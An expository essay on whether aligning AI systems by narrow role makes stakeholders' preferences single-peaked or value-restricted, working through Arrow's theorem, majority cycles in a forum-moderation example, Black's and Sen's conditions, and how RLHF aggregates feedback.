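# Do Narrow AI Roles Make Stakeholders' Preferences Single-Peaked or Value-Restricted?

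## Arrow's theorem and the proposal to align AI systems by role

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's rankings of some options into one ranking or choice for the group. In its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved as a graduate student around 1950, no rule can do this for every possible combination of rankings while also meeting a few modest-looking conditions. The theorem matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because the people whose wishes should guide a system often disagree. Some researchers have proposed deciding what counts as good conduct separately for each role an AI system fills, rather than looking for one set of values that suits every system. Narrowing the question to a role does not guarantee that disagreement becomes more tractable in the precise sense that Arrow's theorem concerns, as a small example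 shows.

### A majority cycle in a narrow role

Suppose an AI system screens posts on an internet forum and does nothing else. When a post is borderline, say a health claim that misleads without being plainly false, the system can remove it, label it with a warning, or leave it up as it is. The forum's members fall into three groups of equal size:

- The remove-first group ranks remove, then label, then leave. Its members want to protect readers and think any step better than none.
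- The label-first group ranks label, then leave, then remove. Its members want to warn readers, but they would sooner do nothing than suppress a post.
- The leave-first group ranks leave, then remove, then label. Its members dislike interference, and they dislike labels most of all, because a label sets the forum's official verdict next to a member's name, whereas removal only enforces a house rule.

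Now let the members vote on the options two at a time.

| Contest | Remove-first group | Label-first group | Leave-first group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or label | remove | label | remove | remove wins, 2 to 1 |
| Label or leave | label | label | leave | label wins, 2 to 1 |
| Leave or remove | remove | leave | leave | leave wins, 2 to 1 |

Remove beats label, label beats leave, and leave beats remove. This is a majority cycle, a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The cycle appears only when the votes are added up, since each of the three rankings is coherent on its own.

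If the forum decides in two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the option that sits out the first round wins. If the first round is "remove" against "label", "remove" wins and then loses to "leave". If it is "label" against "leave", "label" wins and then loses to "remove". Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the policy. The same cycle occurs when the groups differ in size, as long as each makes up less than half of the members.

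*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) offers some evidence on whether real people hold such rankings. A politically balanced panel of lay raters judged whether platforms should label, reduce the distribution of, or remove 368 news articles. The raters reached no consensus on many articles, but they shared a sense of severity, with a majority wanting labels on the most articles and removal on the fewest. The leave-first ranking looks odd by that standard because it goes from the mildest option straight to the harshest. But these totals do not reveal any single rater's full ranking, so they cannot show that nobody holds the leave-first ranking.

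### What Arrow proved

One might hope to cure the forum's trouble with a better voting rule. Arrow's theorem sets a limit to that hope. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, it concerns five conditions on a rule that takes in everyone's rankings and puts out a ranking for the group:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the people could have.
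- Group ordering: the output is always complete and transitive. Complete means that the rule compares any two options, if only to call them equal. Transitive means that if the group ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Pareto: if every person ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how people rank X against Y, and not on where they put some third option.
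- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting satisfies Pareto and independence, and it has no dictator on an unrestricted domain, but it fails the group ordering condition, as the forum found.

Majority voting may fail rarely. When three people each rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts 2,197 combinations when ties are allowed. Those 12 are enough to disqualify majority voting because the first condition requires a rule to work for every combination. The theorem shows only that every rule must break at least one condition, not how often a rule goes wrong.

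Majority preferences cannot form a cycle when there are only two options. If the forum's software could only remove a post or leave it up, leaving it up would win by two groups to one. This solves the problem when only two options are available, but it is less of a solution when there were three and somebody excluded one beforehand, because the outcome then depends on which one was excluded. If "leave" were excluded instead of "label", the same members would choose removal.

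With three or more options, at least one condition must be dropped. Relaxing the demand for a coherent group ranking helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only the group's strict preferences need be transitive, every rule that meets the other conditions gives power to an oligarchy, each of whose members has a veto. One can instead give up independence, or collect more than rankings, such as grades or measures of how strongly people feel. One can also drop the unrestricted domain.

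This last way out requires the designer to know in advance that certain rankings will not occur. Arrow required an unrestricted domain because a designer chooses the rule before learning what people want, so the rule must handle every combination of rankings. Ruling out some combinations does not always help, since majority voting still cycles on a domain that contains only the forum's combination, and no domain could be more restricted. The examples in *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks that rank AI models, include two patterns that do help. In a single-peaked profile, the options can be placed in one left-to-right order, shared by everyone, so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite on either side. In a value-restricted profile, every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks best, that nobody ranks middle,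 or that nobody ranks worst among the three.

### How the theorem entered the alignment debate

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, used Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem to argue that society has no complete ranking for an AI system to follow. They proposed aligning systems with the part of the ranking on which all or nearly all people agree, and observed that this part tends to shrink as the group grows.

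A year later, *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model on these comparisons to score answers, then train the first model to score highly. Mishra treated the people who compare answers as voters. He added a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen: on an unrestricted domain, no rule can respect unanimous preferences and also let each of two people decide some private matter. Mishra concluded that developers should expect a family of models, each aligned for a specific task or group, and no model aligned with everyone.

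That advice assumes that the people a narrow model affects agree more, or disagree in a more orderly way, than people do in general. Neither theorem establishes this. Without it, a narrow model can't avoid Arrow's result, because three people and three options are enough to produce it, however small the task. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions omits unrestricted domain, the one condition that a narrow task could plausibly change.

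Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, took a different exit. Their position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and the lesson they drew from the decades of work since Arrow is that one must weaken independence. They illustrated what follows with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
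|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and three reasonable voting rules each pick a different winner. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, and C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, and A wins. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, and B wins. Without independence, a rule's ranking of B and C can depend on where voters place A. C leads B by 25 Borda points to 24, but if the four voters in the first row moved A down to second place, B would lead C by 28 to 25, even though no voter had changed their preference between B and C.

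*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that the usual scoring model in RLHF, given unlimited comparisons and full flexibility, orders answers by their Borda scores. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict, the model orders answers by the number of majority contests they win. If every pair is compared equally often, the forum's three options tie under either method, because each wins one contest and all have the same Borda score. In the idealised formula for the final training step, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score. Equal scores cancel out, so even flawless feedback from all three groups would leave the system as likely to remove, label or leave the post as it was before that step.

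### Norms for roles instead of aggregated preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the goal of aggregating preferences. It argues that preferences are evidence of what people value and should not themselves be the target of alignment. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For instance, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and assistants should avoid harmful language.

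Part of their case is that current practice already resembles alignment by role. The people who compare answers in RLHF seldom report what they want all things considered. They answer narrower questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions, and so judge how good it is as a response of its kind. The rest of their case is largely practical. A system that follows norms has to learn a limited set of constraints instead of everybody's preferences, and the public can debate high-level requirements without going into every detail of training. Developers also don't have to be impartially benevolent, since norms can serve parties who are mostly self-interested.

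They also write that agreeing on norms and principles is "likely to be far easier" than agreeing on a scale that ranks all consequences or compares everyone's preferences. This is plausible, though they support it with argument, not measurement. But agreeing on such a scale is close to impossible, so agreeing on norms and principles could be far easier and still be too hard for a forum with three groups of members.

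For cases where agreement fails, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could use norms that the parties would accept in a hypothetical negotiation. They also suggest that each party could run its own system if the system hardly affects outsiders, and they see reason to hope that the parties will at least settle on minimal safety standards for systems that do. Separate systems would not help a forum that must treat each post the same way for all readers, and a minimal standard would presumably deal with flagrant posts but leave borderline ones in dispute.

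They never claim that people's rankings of role norms are single-peaked or value-restricted, and their argument does not depend on it. They might even reply that Arrow's theorem is irrelevant, because negotiation among people who owe each other reasons is not a vote. That reply works as long as the negotiation ends in consensus. If several norms remain in contention and the system has to ship, somebody must choose by some rule, and Arrow's conditions apply to that rule if it uses only rankings. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that the written "constitutions" some developers train models to follow are themselves the product of aggregating people's preferences, at a higher level.

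A narrow setting does help a person rank the options, which is easy to confuse with this further step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in bounded matters such as buying groceries or planning a trip, a person can usually weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, and arrive at a complete ranking. Over the whole of life, the same person may find many options impossible to compare. This makes one person's preferences more coherent in the narrow setting, but Arrow's theorem already assumes that everyone has a complete ranking, as every member of the forum does.

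### What the stakeholders rank

Testing the further step requires fixing the options and the people who rank them. The options are candidate norms for one role, and everyone ranks the same list. These norms are standing rules of conduct rather than single outputs or whole visions of society. In the forum, they are "remove borderline posts", "label borderline posts" and "leave borderline posts up".

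The people are the stakeholders, meaning anyone whose ranking counts. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone a system will affect, and add that some, such as small children, may need others to speak for them. For the forum, the stakeholders could include people who post, people who read, the moderators, and the people the posts are about. The choice of stakeholders matters because omitting the leave-first group removes the cycle.

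It also matters how narrow the role is. Screening posts is a bounded task, with limits on what the system does and on what counts as doing it well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat "general assistant" as a role too, and say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and refuses to harm others. However, they distinguish general assistants from systems of local scope and leave the assistant's exact norms for society to decide. A general assistant may be asked about medicine one minute and an election the next, so its role excludes almost no subject of dispute. If roles impose order on disagreement, the effect should appear first in narrow roles.

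Alignment research has mostly overlooked this possibility. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that most work combining alignment with social choice still treats the options as an unstructured list, with nothing in their nature to limit how people might rank them. The role proposal raises the question of whether narrowing the options to norms for a single role limits those rankings. Given at least three candidate norms for a narrow role, can a designer tell from that restriction, before asking anyone, that the rankings of the people who count will be single-peaked or value-restricted? If so, the role excludes some combinations of rankings from the start, and these must include the forum's.

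## Single-peakedness and value restriction: what they require and why they work

The Scottish economist Duncan Black identified the first pattern of rankings known to prevent majority cycles, single-peakedness. *On the Rationale of Group Decision-Making* (Black, 1948) considers a committee voting on motions that fall along a line, such as proposals for the legal school-leaving age. Members' rankings of such motions are plausibly single-peaked. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of tax rates, where it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite rate was 20% ranked 70% second and 40% third.

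### Single-peaked profiles

An axis is a left-to-right order of the options. A person's ranking is single-peaked on an axis if, whenever option b lies between the person's favourite and option a, the person prefers b to a. A profile is the list of everyone's rankings of the same options. It is single-peaked if every ranking in it is single-peaked on the same axis.

This definition compares only options on the same side of the favourite, so someone whose favourite tax rate is 20% may rank either 10% or 40% second. It doesn't use distances between options, and nobody has to say how strongly they feel.

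An equivalent condition is often easier to check. If a, b and c appear in that order along the axis, nobody may rank b below both a and c. Such a ranking has a valley at b, so it cannot be single-peaked, because the person's favourite lies on one side of b and the person prefers an option on the other side to b. Conversely, if a ranking is not single-peaked, the person prefers some option a to an option b that lies between a and the favourite. The person also prefers the favourite to b, so the ranking has a valley at b.

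The forum's three options for borderline posts, from the previous section, have a natural order of severity: leave, label, remove. With this order as the axis, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked. The last column of the table shows whether each ranking can help produce the forum's majority cycle, which runs from remove to label to leave and back to remove, or the opposite cycle.

| Ranking, best to worst | Single-peaked on leave–label–remove? | Cycle |
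|---|---|---|
| leave, label, remove | yes | opposite |
| label, leave, remove | yes | forum's |
| label, remove, leave | yes | opposite |
| remove, label, leave | yes | forum's |
| leave, remove, label | no, valley at label | forum's |
| remove, leave, label | no, valley at label | opposite |

The leave-first group holds the ranking in the fifth row. Choosing a different axis would not make the forum's rankings single-peaked. A single-peaked ranking must put one end of the axis last, because a last-place option between the ends would create a valley. The forum's three groups each put a different option last, so whichever option goes in the middle, one group's ranking has a valley there.

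For m options, 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked on a given axis. The worst option in such a ranking must be at one end of the axis, the next worst must be at one end of what remains, and so on up the ranking. This gives two choices at each of m−1 steps, and the last remaining option goes at the top. The result is 8 of 24 rankings for four options, 16 of 120 for five, and 512 of more than 3.6 million for ten.

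Single-peakedness is a property of a whole profile. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that any strict ranking is single-peaked on some axis, such as one that lists the options in that person's own order of preference. With three options, any two people share an axis, because there is always an option that neither ranks last, and it can go in the middle. A designer who interviews stakeholders one at a time might therefore find that each has an orderly scale in mind, and still end up with the forum's profile because the scales differ. The shared axis also need not mean anything. List and colleagues use "left" and "right" in a purely geometric sense, and an axis of severity or cost is only one way a common order might arise.

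### Black's median result

Suppose a profile is single-peaked and the number of people, n, is odd. If the people are lined up by where their favourites fall on the axis, let c be the favourite of the person in the middle. For any option a to the left of c, the middle person prefers c to a. So does everyone further right in the line, because c is either their favourite or lies between a and their favourite. Together they number (n+1)/2, which is a majority. The same argument, mirrored, covers the options to the right of c. So c beats every other option in a pairwise vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

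The result extends from a winner to a full group ranking. Deleting an option cannot create a valley, so if the winner c is removed from everyone's list, the shorter rankings are still single-peaked and also have a Condorcet winner. Repeating this puts all the options in order, with each one beating everything below it, so majority preferences are transitive.

Suppose the forum has 101 members whose rankings are all single-peaked on the severity axis, and 36 like "leave" best, 25 like "label" best and 40 like "remove" best. The median member, the 51st when members are ordered by the severity of their favourite, favours "label". It beats "leave" by 65 votes to 36 and "remove" by 61 to 40, although the fewest members rank it first. Choosing the median favourite also gives members no reason to misreport their own, which matters most for roles with a single adjustable setting.

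The group ranking may be one that no individual holds. Add a fourth option, reducing a post's distribution, between "label" and "remove" on the axis, and take three members:

- Member 1 ranks leave, label, reduce, remove.
- Member 2 ranks label, reduce, remove, leave.
- Member 3 ranks reduce, label, leave, remove.

All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis. The majority ranking is label, reduce, leave, remove, which no member holds. This example is adapted from Elkind and colleagues, who prove that with an odd number of people the majority ranking is still always single-peaked on the same axis.

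With an even number of people, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose two members rank "label" first, "leave" second and "remove" third, while two rank "remove" first, "label" second and "leave" third. Both rankings are single-peaked on the severity axis. "Leave" ties with "remove", and "remove" ties with "label", so a transitive group ranking would have to place "leave" at least as high as "label". But all four members prefer "label" to "leave", so majority voting fails Arrow's group ordering condition on this profile. The problem is limited, because there is no majority cycle and neither "label" nor "remove" loses to any option. Black's own remedy for such ties was to let the chair decide (Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*).

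Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, treat this failure as a coincidence that a theory can reasonably set aside, since it requires an exactly even split. They model the population as a continuum and require majority preferences to be transitive only when no pair of options splits the population exactly in half. That seems fair for a role with thousands of stakeholders, but a panel of six might want a tie-breaking rule.

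Indifference can cause the same problem even when the total is odd. Suppose one member ranks leave, label, remove, a second ranks label, remove, leave, and a third is indifferent among all three. "Leave" ties with each of the other options, one vote to one, while "label" beats "remove" by two to none. Mintz-Woo (2009), in *“A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions” by Amartya K. Sen*, presents a profile of this form as a counterexample to a later statement of Black's theorem that allowed general indifference. Sen fixed the problem by requiring an odd number of concerned people, meaning those who are not indifferent among all the options in question. In what follows, everyone has a strict ranking unless noted otherwise.

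### Value restriction

Black's condition is stronger than necessary to avoid cycles. *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada 1964) gave further sufficient conditions, and *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen 1966) brought these and others under a more general condition, value restriction. It requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks best, one that nobody ranks middle, or one that nobody ranks worst. The option and the position nobody gives it can differ from one set of three to another.

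The table takes "label" as the restricted option and shows what each form would mean for the forum.

| Restriction | Rankings that remain | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|
| Label is never worst | leave, label, remove; label, leave, remove; label, remove, leave; remove, label, leave | Everyone regards a label as a compromise between the extremes |
| Label is never best | leave, label, remove; leave, remove, label; remove, label, leave; remove, leave, label | Everyone thinks the forum should either act firmly or stay out of it |
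| Label is never middle | label, leave, remove; label, remove, leave; leave, remove, label; remove, leave, label | Members either strongly favour official labels or cannot stand them |

Dasgupta and Maskin (2003) gave French presidential elections as an example of the "never middle" form. They wrote that the Gaullist and Socialist candidates aroused little passion, while voters ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen of the National Front either first or last.

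To prove that value restriction excludes cycles, suppose that majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Any two of these majorities share at least one person, since each contains more than half the population. Somebody therefore prefers a to b and b to c, and so ranks the options a, b, c. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks them b, c, a, and somebody ranks them c, a, b. These three people rank each option best once, middle once and worst once. The profile is therefore not value-restricted, since value restriction requires at least one of the three options to be never ranked best, never ranked middle, or never ranked worst.

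That rules out cycles among three options. With an odd number of people there are no ties, so any longer cycle implies a cycle among three of its options. If a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, then either c beats a, and a, b and c form a cycle, or a beats c, and a, c and d form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle, so a value-restricted profile has no majority cycle, and its majority preferences are transitive.

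Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen’s possibility theorem on majority decisions*, restate the condition in an easily tested form. The six rankings of three options fall into two cycles, shown in the last column of the first table. Within each cycle, every option occupies every position exactly once. Forbidding people to rank "label" worst therefore excludes one ranking from the forum's cycle (leave, remove, label) and one from the opposite cycle (remove, leave, label). Barring any option from any position likewise excludes one ranking from each cycle. There are nine such restrictions and nine ways to pick one ranking from each cycle, and each restriction excludes a different pair. So a profile is value-restricted exactly when, for every three options, at least one ranking is missing from each cycle. The forum's profile fails because it contains all three rankings from the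 forum's own cycle, even though it contains none from the opposite cycle.

A small change in one group's ranking would fix this. If the leave-first group came to prefer labels to removal, it would rank leave, label, remove. No group would then put "label" last, and with three equal groups, "label" would beat each alternative by two to one.

### How single-peakedness fits in

Single-peakedness implies the "never worst" form of value restriction. Among any three options, the one between the other two on the axis is never ranked worst, because a person's preference would then fall and rise again along the axis. With exactly three options, the converse also holds, because placing the never-worst option in the middle makes every ranking single-peaked.

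With four or more options, a profile can satisfy "never worst" everywhere without being single-peaked. Suppose one forum member ranks the options, from best to worst, as leave, label, reduce, remove, and another ranks them remove, label, reduce, leave. Both prefer an open label to a quiet cut in distribution. "Leave" and "remove" must be the two ends of any suitable axis, since each is one member's worst option. The second member then has a valley at "reduce" if it is placed next to "remove", and the first member has one if it is placed next to "leave". No axis works, even though every set of three options contains one that neither member ranks worst, because two people can rank at most two of the three worst. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015), in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, describe the general pattern, in which two people rank three options in opposite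 orders but agree that a fourth is better than the middle one. They report that a profile is single-peaked exactly when it satisfies "never worst" for every three options and contains no such pair of people.

The "never best" form of value restriction corresponds to single-caved profiles, which are single-peaked profiles turned upside down. Everyone has a least favourite point on the axis and likes options more the further they are from it, so among any three options, the one between the other two is never best. Elkind and colleagues give the example of where to put a polluting factory, which people want far from their own homes. The "never middle" form corresponds to group-separable profiles.

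### Group-separable and single-crossing profiles

A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more options can be split into two parts so that each person prefers everything in one part to everything in the other, though people may differ on which part they prefer. This would happen if the forum's members all decided first whether the forum should intervene, and then compared kinds of intervention. "Leave" would form one part, and "label" and "remove" the other, so everyone would put "leave" either first or last.

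In a group-separable profile, splitting any three options into two parts leaves one option alone, and nobody can rank that option between the other two. Every such profile is therefore value-restricted. This means a shared order of questions can prevent cycles without a shared scale.

A profile is single-crossing if the people, rather than the options, can be lined up so that, for any two options, preference between them switches at most once along the line. In the standard example, voters are lined up by income, and if one of them prefers a higher income tax rate to a lower one, everyone poorer plausibly does too. Stakeholders in an AI system might line up similarly by risk tolerance, if that one trait determined all their rankings.

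For three options, the link to value restriction is short. Suppose a profile contained the three rankings that make up a cycle:

- Person 1 ranks a, b, c, and is the only one of the three who prefers a to c.
- Person 2 ranks b, c, a, and is the only one who prefers b to a.
- Person 3 ranks c, a, b, and is the only one who prefers c to b.

However these three people are lined up, the one in the middle disagrees with the other two about some pair of options, so preference on that pair switches and then switches back. A single-crossing profile doesn't allow this, so it must lack at least one ranking from each cycle, which is value restriction. The argument applies to any three options, so it also covers longer lists.

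Single-crossing profiles have a stronger median property than single-peaked ones. When the number of people is odd, the whole ranking of the middle person in the single-crossing order matches the majority ranking, whereas the median member of a single-peaked profile identifies only the majority winner. Neither condition implies the other in general. For example, the rankings abc, cab and cba are single-crossing in that order, but someone ranks each of the three options last, so no axis makes the profile single-peaked.

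When there are more than a few options, each of these conditions excludes most of the possible rankings. The table shows Elkind and colleagues' figures for the largest number of different rankings that each kind of profile can contain.

| Options | All rankings | Single-crossing | Single-peaked | Value-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
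| 6 | 720 | 16 | 32 | 45 |

Group-separable profiles have the same limit on the number of different rankings as single-peaked ones. Value restriction is the most permissive of the conditions, but only slightly. If stakeholders compare five candidate norms for a role, a value-restricted profile can contain at most 20 of the 120 possible rankings.

### Whether a weaker condition would do

For a particular profile, value restriction is sufficient but not necessary to avoid a majority cycle. If more than half the forum's members belonged to the remove-first group, their ranking would prevail whatever the others thought. Elsholtz and List give an exact test for three options. For each of the three rankings in one cycle, the test subtracts the number of people who hold the exact reverse from the number who hold the ranking itself. Majority preferences are cyclical if and only if the three differences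 have the same sign and each is smaller in absolute value than half the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose each of the forum's groups has 30 members, and 11 newcomers join who rank leave first, label second and remove last, the reverse of the remove-first ranking. The differences are then 19, 30 and 30. Each is less than half their sum, 39.5, so the cycle remains. If 31 newcomers join instead, the first difference becomes −1, and the cycle disappears.

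This test needs a head count, which a designer does not have before asking anyone. At best, the designer might be able to infer from the role which rankings people could hold. Inada (1969), in *The Simple Majority Decision Rule*, framed the problem this way, with each person free to hold any ranking on a list of permitted ones. Sen and the economist Prasanta Pattanaik also published necessary and sufficient conditions in 1969. Dasgupta and Maskin report Sen and Pattanaik's result for strict rankings and an odd number of people: majority preferences are transitive for every profile drawn from the list if and only if, for any three options, the list lacks at least one ranking from each cycle. This condition is value restriction applied to the list. When people can be indifferent between options, further conditions apply that neither imply value restriction nor follow from it.

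The proof above establishes the sufficiency half of that result, and an example establishes the necessity half. Suppose the list contains all three of the forum's rankings, and there are 101 members. 50 of them could be remove-first, 50 label-first and one leave-first. "Remove" then beats "label" by 51 to 50, "label" beats "leave" by 100 to 1, and "leave" beats "remove" by 51 to 50. So a designer who plans to use majority voting needs value restriction to get a guarantee that holds however many members have each ranking.

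### Arrow's remaining conditions

Excluding cycles satisfies one of Arrow's conditions, but majority voting must also meet the others on the same domain. Here the domain contains every profile that an odd number of people, three or more, can form by each choosing a ranking from a value-restricted list with at least two different rankings.

- Unrestricted domain: this is the condition that the designer gives up. The rule still has to handle every profile in the smaller domain, and majority voting does.
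- Group ordering: with an odd number of strict rankings, every pair of options has a winner, so the group ranking is complete. Value restriction makes it transitive.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers X to Y, then a majority does.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the vote between X and Y depends only on how many people prefer X to Y.
- Non-dictatorship: choose two options that two rankings on the list place in opposite orders. Give one of these rankings to any one person and the other to everybody else. The group follows the others, so that person is not a dictator.

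Majority voting also treats all people alike (anonymity) and all options alike (neutrality), which is more than Arrow asked for. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if any rule satisfies Pareto, anonymity, neutrality (defined to include independence), and transitivity apart from exact ties on some domain, then majority voting does too. No rule can therefore have all these properties in a forum whose members could hold all three of its rankings, because majority voting can violate transitivity there.

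A voting rule can escape Arrow's theorem by giving up neutrality, the requirement to treat all options alike. Suppose only the forum's three rankings are possible, and the forum adopts a default order of leave, label, remove. It reverses the order of two options only when every member prefers the reverse. Whichever of the three rankings the members hold, the result is transitive, and the rule satisfies Pareto and independence and has no dictator. Dasgupta and Maskin call this type of rule unanimity rule with an order of precedence. When the members split equally among the three rankings, the rule puts "leave" first, although two thirds of them prefer "label" to "leave". So value restriction is the exact requirement for majority voting, but a rule biased towards one option can sometimes meet Arrow's conditions without it.

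### Measuring how close a profile comes

In a large population, one person with an unusual ranking is enough to break single-peakedness. List and colleagues therefore use a measure of how nearly a profile satisfies it, which Richard Niemi and Christian List had proposed earlier. The profile's proximity to single-peakedness, S, is the largest share of people whose rankings are all single-peaked on one common axis. It equals 1 when the whole profile is single-peaked.

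For strict rankings of m options, S is at least 2^(m−1)/m!, which is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. Each person's ranking is single-peaked on 2^(m−1) of the m! possible axes, so an axis chosen at random fits that fraction of people on average, and the best axis fits at least as many. S equals this bound when all m! rankings are equally common.

The meaning of a given value of S therefore depends on the number of options. With three options, 2/3 is the lowest possible score, which the forum's three equal groups get, but with five options it is five times the minimum. The number of axes to try also grows, from three with three options to 60 with five, counting an axis and its mirror image as one. For long lists of options, the search becomes hard. Bredereck and colleagues list as NP-complete the task of making a profile single-peaked by deleting as few people as possible,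 so no method is known that is efficient in every case.

A high S makes cycles less likely. List and colleagues generated a million random profiles over three options and found that, in groups of 101 people, a Condorcet winner was more common when S was higher. But only S = 1 guarantees that there is no cycle. In the 101-member forum with a single leave-first member, the other 100 members fit the severity axis, so S is above 0.99, yet the majorities still form a cycle.

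A low S does not imply a cycle either, because S measures only how close a profile is to being single-peaked. If nobody ranks "label" first and the four remaining rankings are about equally common, S is only about 3/4, but the profile is value-restricted, so no majority cycle can occur.

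## Why narrowing a task need not remove majority cycles

A narrow role may well reduce how much stakeholders disagree, but that need not make their preferences single-peaked or value-restricted. For example, people who differ about almost everything can still agree that a system for screening posts shouldn't insult the people who wrote them. Both conditions concern which rankings occur together, so a group can satisfy or violate both whether its members disagree about everything or almost nothing.

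### The amount of disagreement and its shape

Suppose a role has 100 candidate norms, and 60% of stakeholders rank them from 1 to 100 while the other 40% rank them from 100 to 1. The two camps disagree about all 4,950 pairs of norms. Their preferences are still single-peaked when the norms are placed in numerical order, because one camp's preference falls steadily from left to right and the other's rises. The larger camp wins every pairwise vote, so the majority ranking matches its own and has no cycle.

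In another group, everyone ranks 97 of the norms in the same order and below the other three. The group splits into equal thirds over those three, with the same cyclic pattern as the forum's members. Any two people agree on at least 4,948 of the 4,950 pairs of norms. Yet there is no Condorcet winner, because each of the top three norms loses to one of the other two, and the remaining 97 lose to all three.

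The effect of the cycle also depends on where the three disputed norms rank. If they were at the bottom of everyone's list, the norm at the top would win every vote, and the cycle would affect only the lower end of the group ranking. But a narrow role could easily put the disputed norms at the top, since people may readily agree on which norms are plainly unsuitable but struggle to agree on which serious candidate is best. Voting would still narrow the choice to those three.

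Swap distance makes the comparison exact by counting the pairs of options that two people rank in opposite orders. With the forum's three options, it ranges from 0 to 3.

| Rankings in the group | Largest swap distance | Can majorities cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| remove, label, leave; label, remove, leave | 1 | no |
| remove, label, leave; label, leave, remove; leave, remove, label | 2 | yes |
| remove, label, leave; leave, label, remove | 3 | no |

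The group in the last row has the most disagreement, yet it is safe from majority cycles. Its disagreement is also the highest on average, not only by the largest distance, which the table gives. In a large population split equally among the three groups in the middle row, two people picked at random differ on 1.33 pairs on average. In a population split almost evenly between the two opposite camps, they differ on about 1.5.

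*Beyond Arrow* includes a theorem that majority preferences are transitive whenever no two rankings in a profile differ on more than one pair, but the proof shows how restrictive this condition is. If two rankings differ on exactly one pair, the two options in that pair must be adjacent, since moving an option past a third would change another comparison. Everyone who departs from the first person's ranking must swap the same pair, because two people who swapped different pairs would differ from each other on both. The group therefore holds at most two rankings, which differ only in the order of two adjacent options. Majority voting can decide that pair either way, or tie on it, without affecting the rest of the ranking, so the result holds for even-numbered groups as well as odd ones.

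The theorem was meant for performance metrics that measure nearly the same thing, where such agreement is plausible. Among stakeholders, it would mean near-unanimity. The limit can't be raised, because any two of the forum's three rankings differ on only two pairs. A designer who knows that a role keeps disagreement small, but not within that limit, still has no guarantee against a cycle.

### What removing options does

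A role can also shorten the list of norms. Removing norms never creates a cycle among those that remain, because the result of a vote between two norms doesn't depend on what else is on the list. It breaks a cycle only if one of the removed norms was part of that cycle.

But removing an option can turn a harmless cycle into a harmful one. Suppose every forum member's first choice is for the system to ask authors to correct their own posts, while majority preferences cycle among "remove", "label" and "leave". Asking for a correction beats each of the other options in a majority vote. If the role forbids the system from contacting members, that option disappears, leaving only the cycle and no Condorcet winner.

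Narrowing the role may also reduce the number of stakeholders, which can create a new cycle. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters, who in the forum would be two remove-first members, one label-first member and one leave-first member. "Remove" beats "label" by three votes to one and ties with "leave", so no option defeats it. If one of the remove-first members no longer counts as a stakeholder, the preferences of the remaining three produce the forum's cycle.

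A single-peaked profile stays single-peaked after any options and voters are removed. Elkind and colleagues call such a condition hereditary. Value restriction is also hereditary, because a ranking that nobody holds over three options is still missing after some people leave. Narrowing a role therefore preserves these patterns where they already exist. It can also produce them by removing the options or people that prevented them, but it is not guaranteed to.

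What a shorter list does reduce is the chance of a cycle when people's rankings are random. The standard model draws each person's ranking independently, with every strict ranking equally likely. With three options, the chance of a majority cycle is:

- 5.6% for three people
- 6.9% for five people (540 of 7,776 combinations)
- close to 8.8% for very large groups.

The last figure comes from the margins in three votes: remove over label, label over leave, and leave over remove. In a large group these margins are approximately normally distributed, with a correlation of −1/3 between any two. The chance that all three have the same sign, and so form a cycle, is 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or 0.0877. With four options, the chance that a large group has no Condorcet winner is about 17.5%. Cutting four norms to three therefore roughly halves the risk, and cutting them to two eliminates it.

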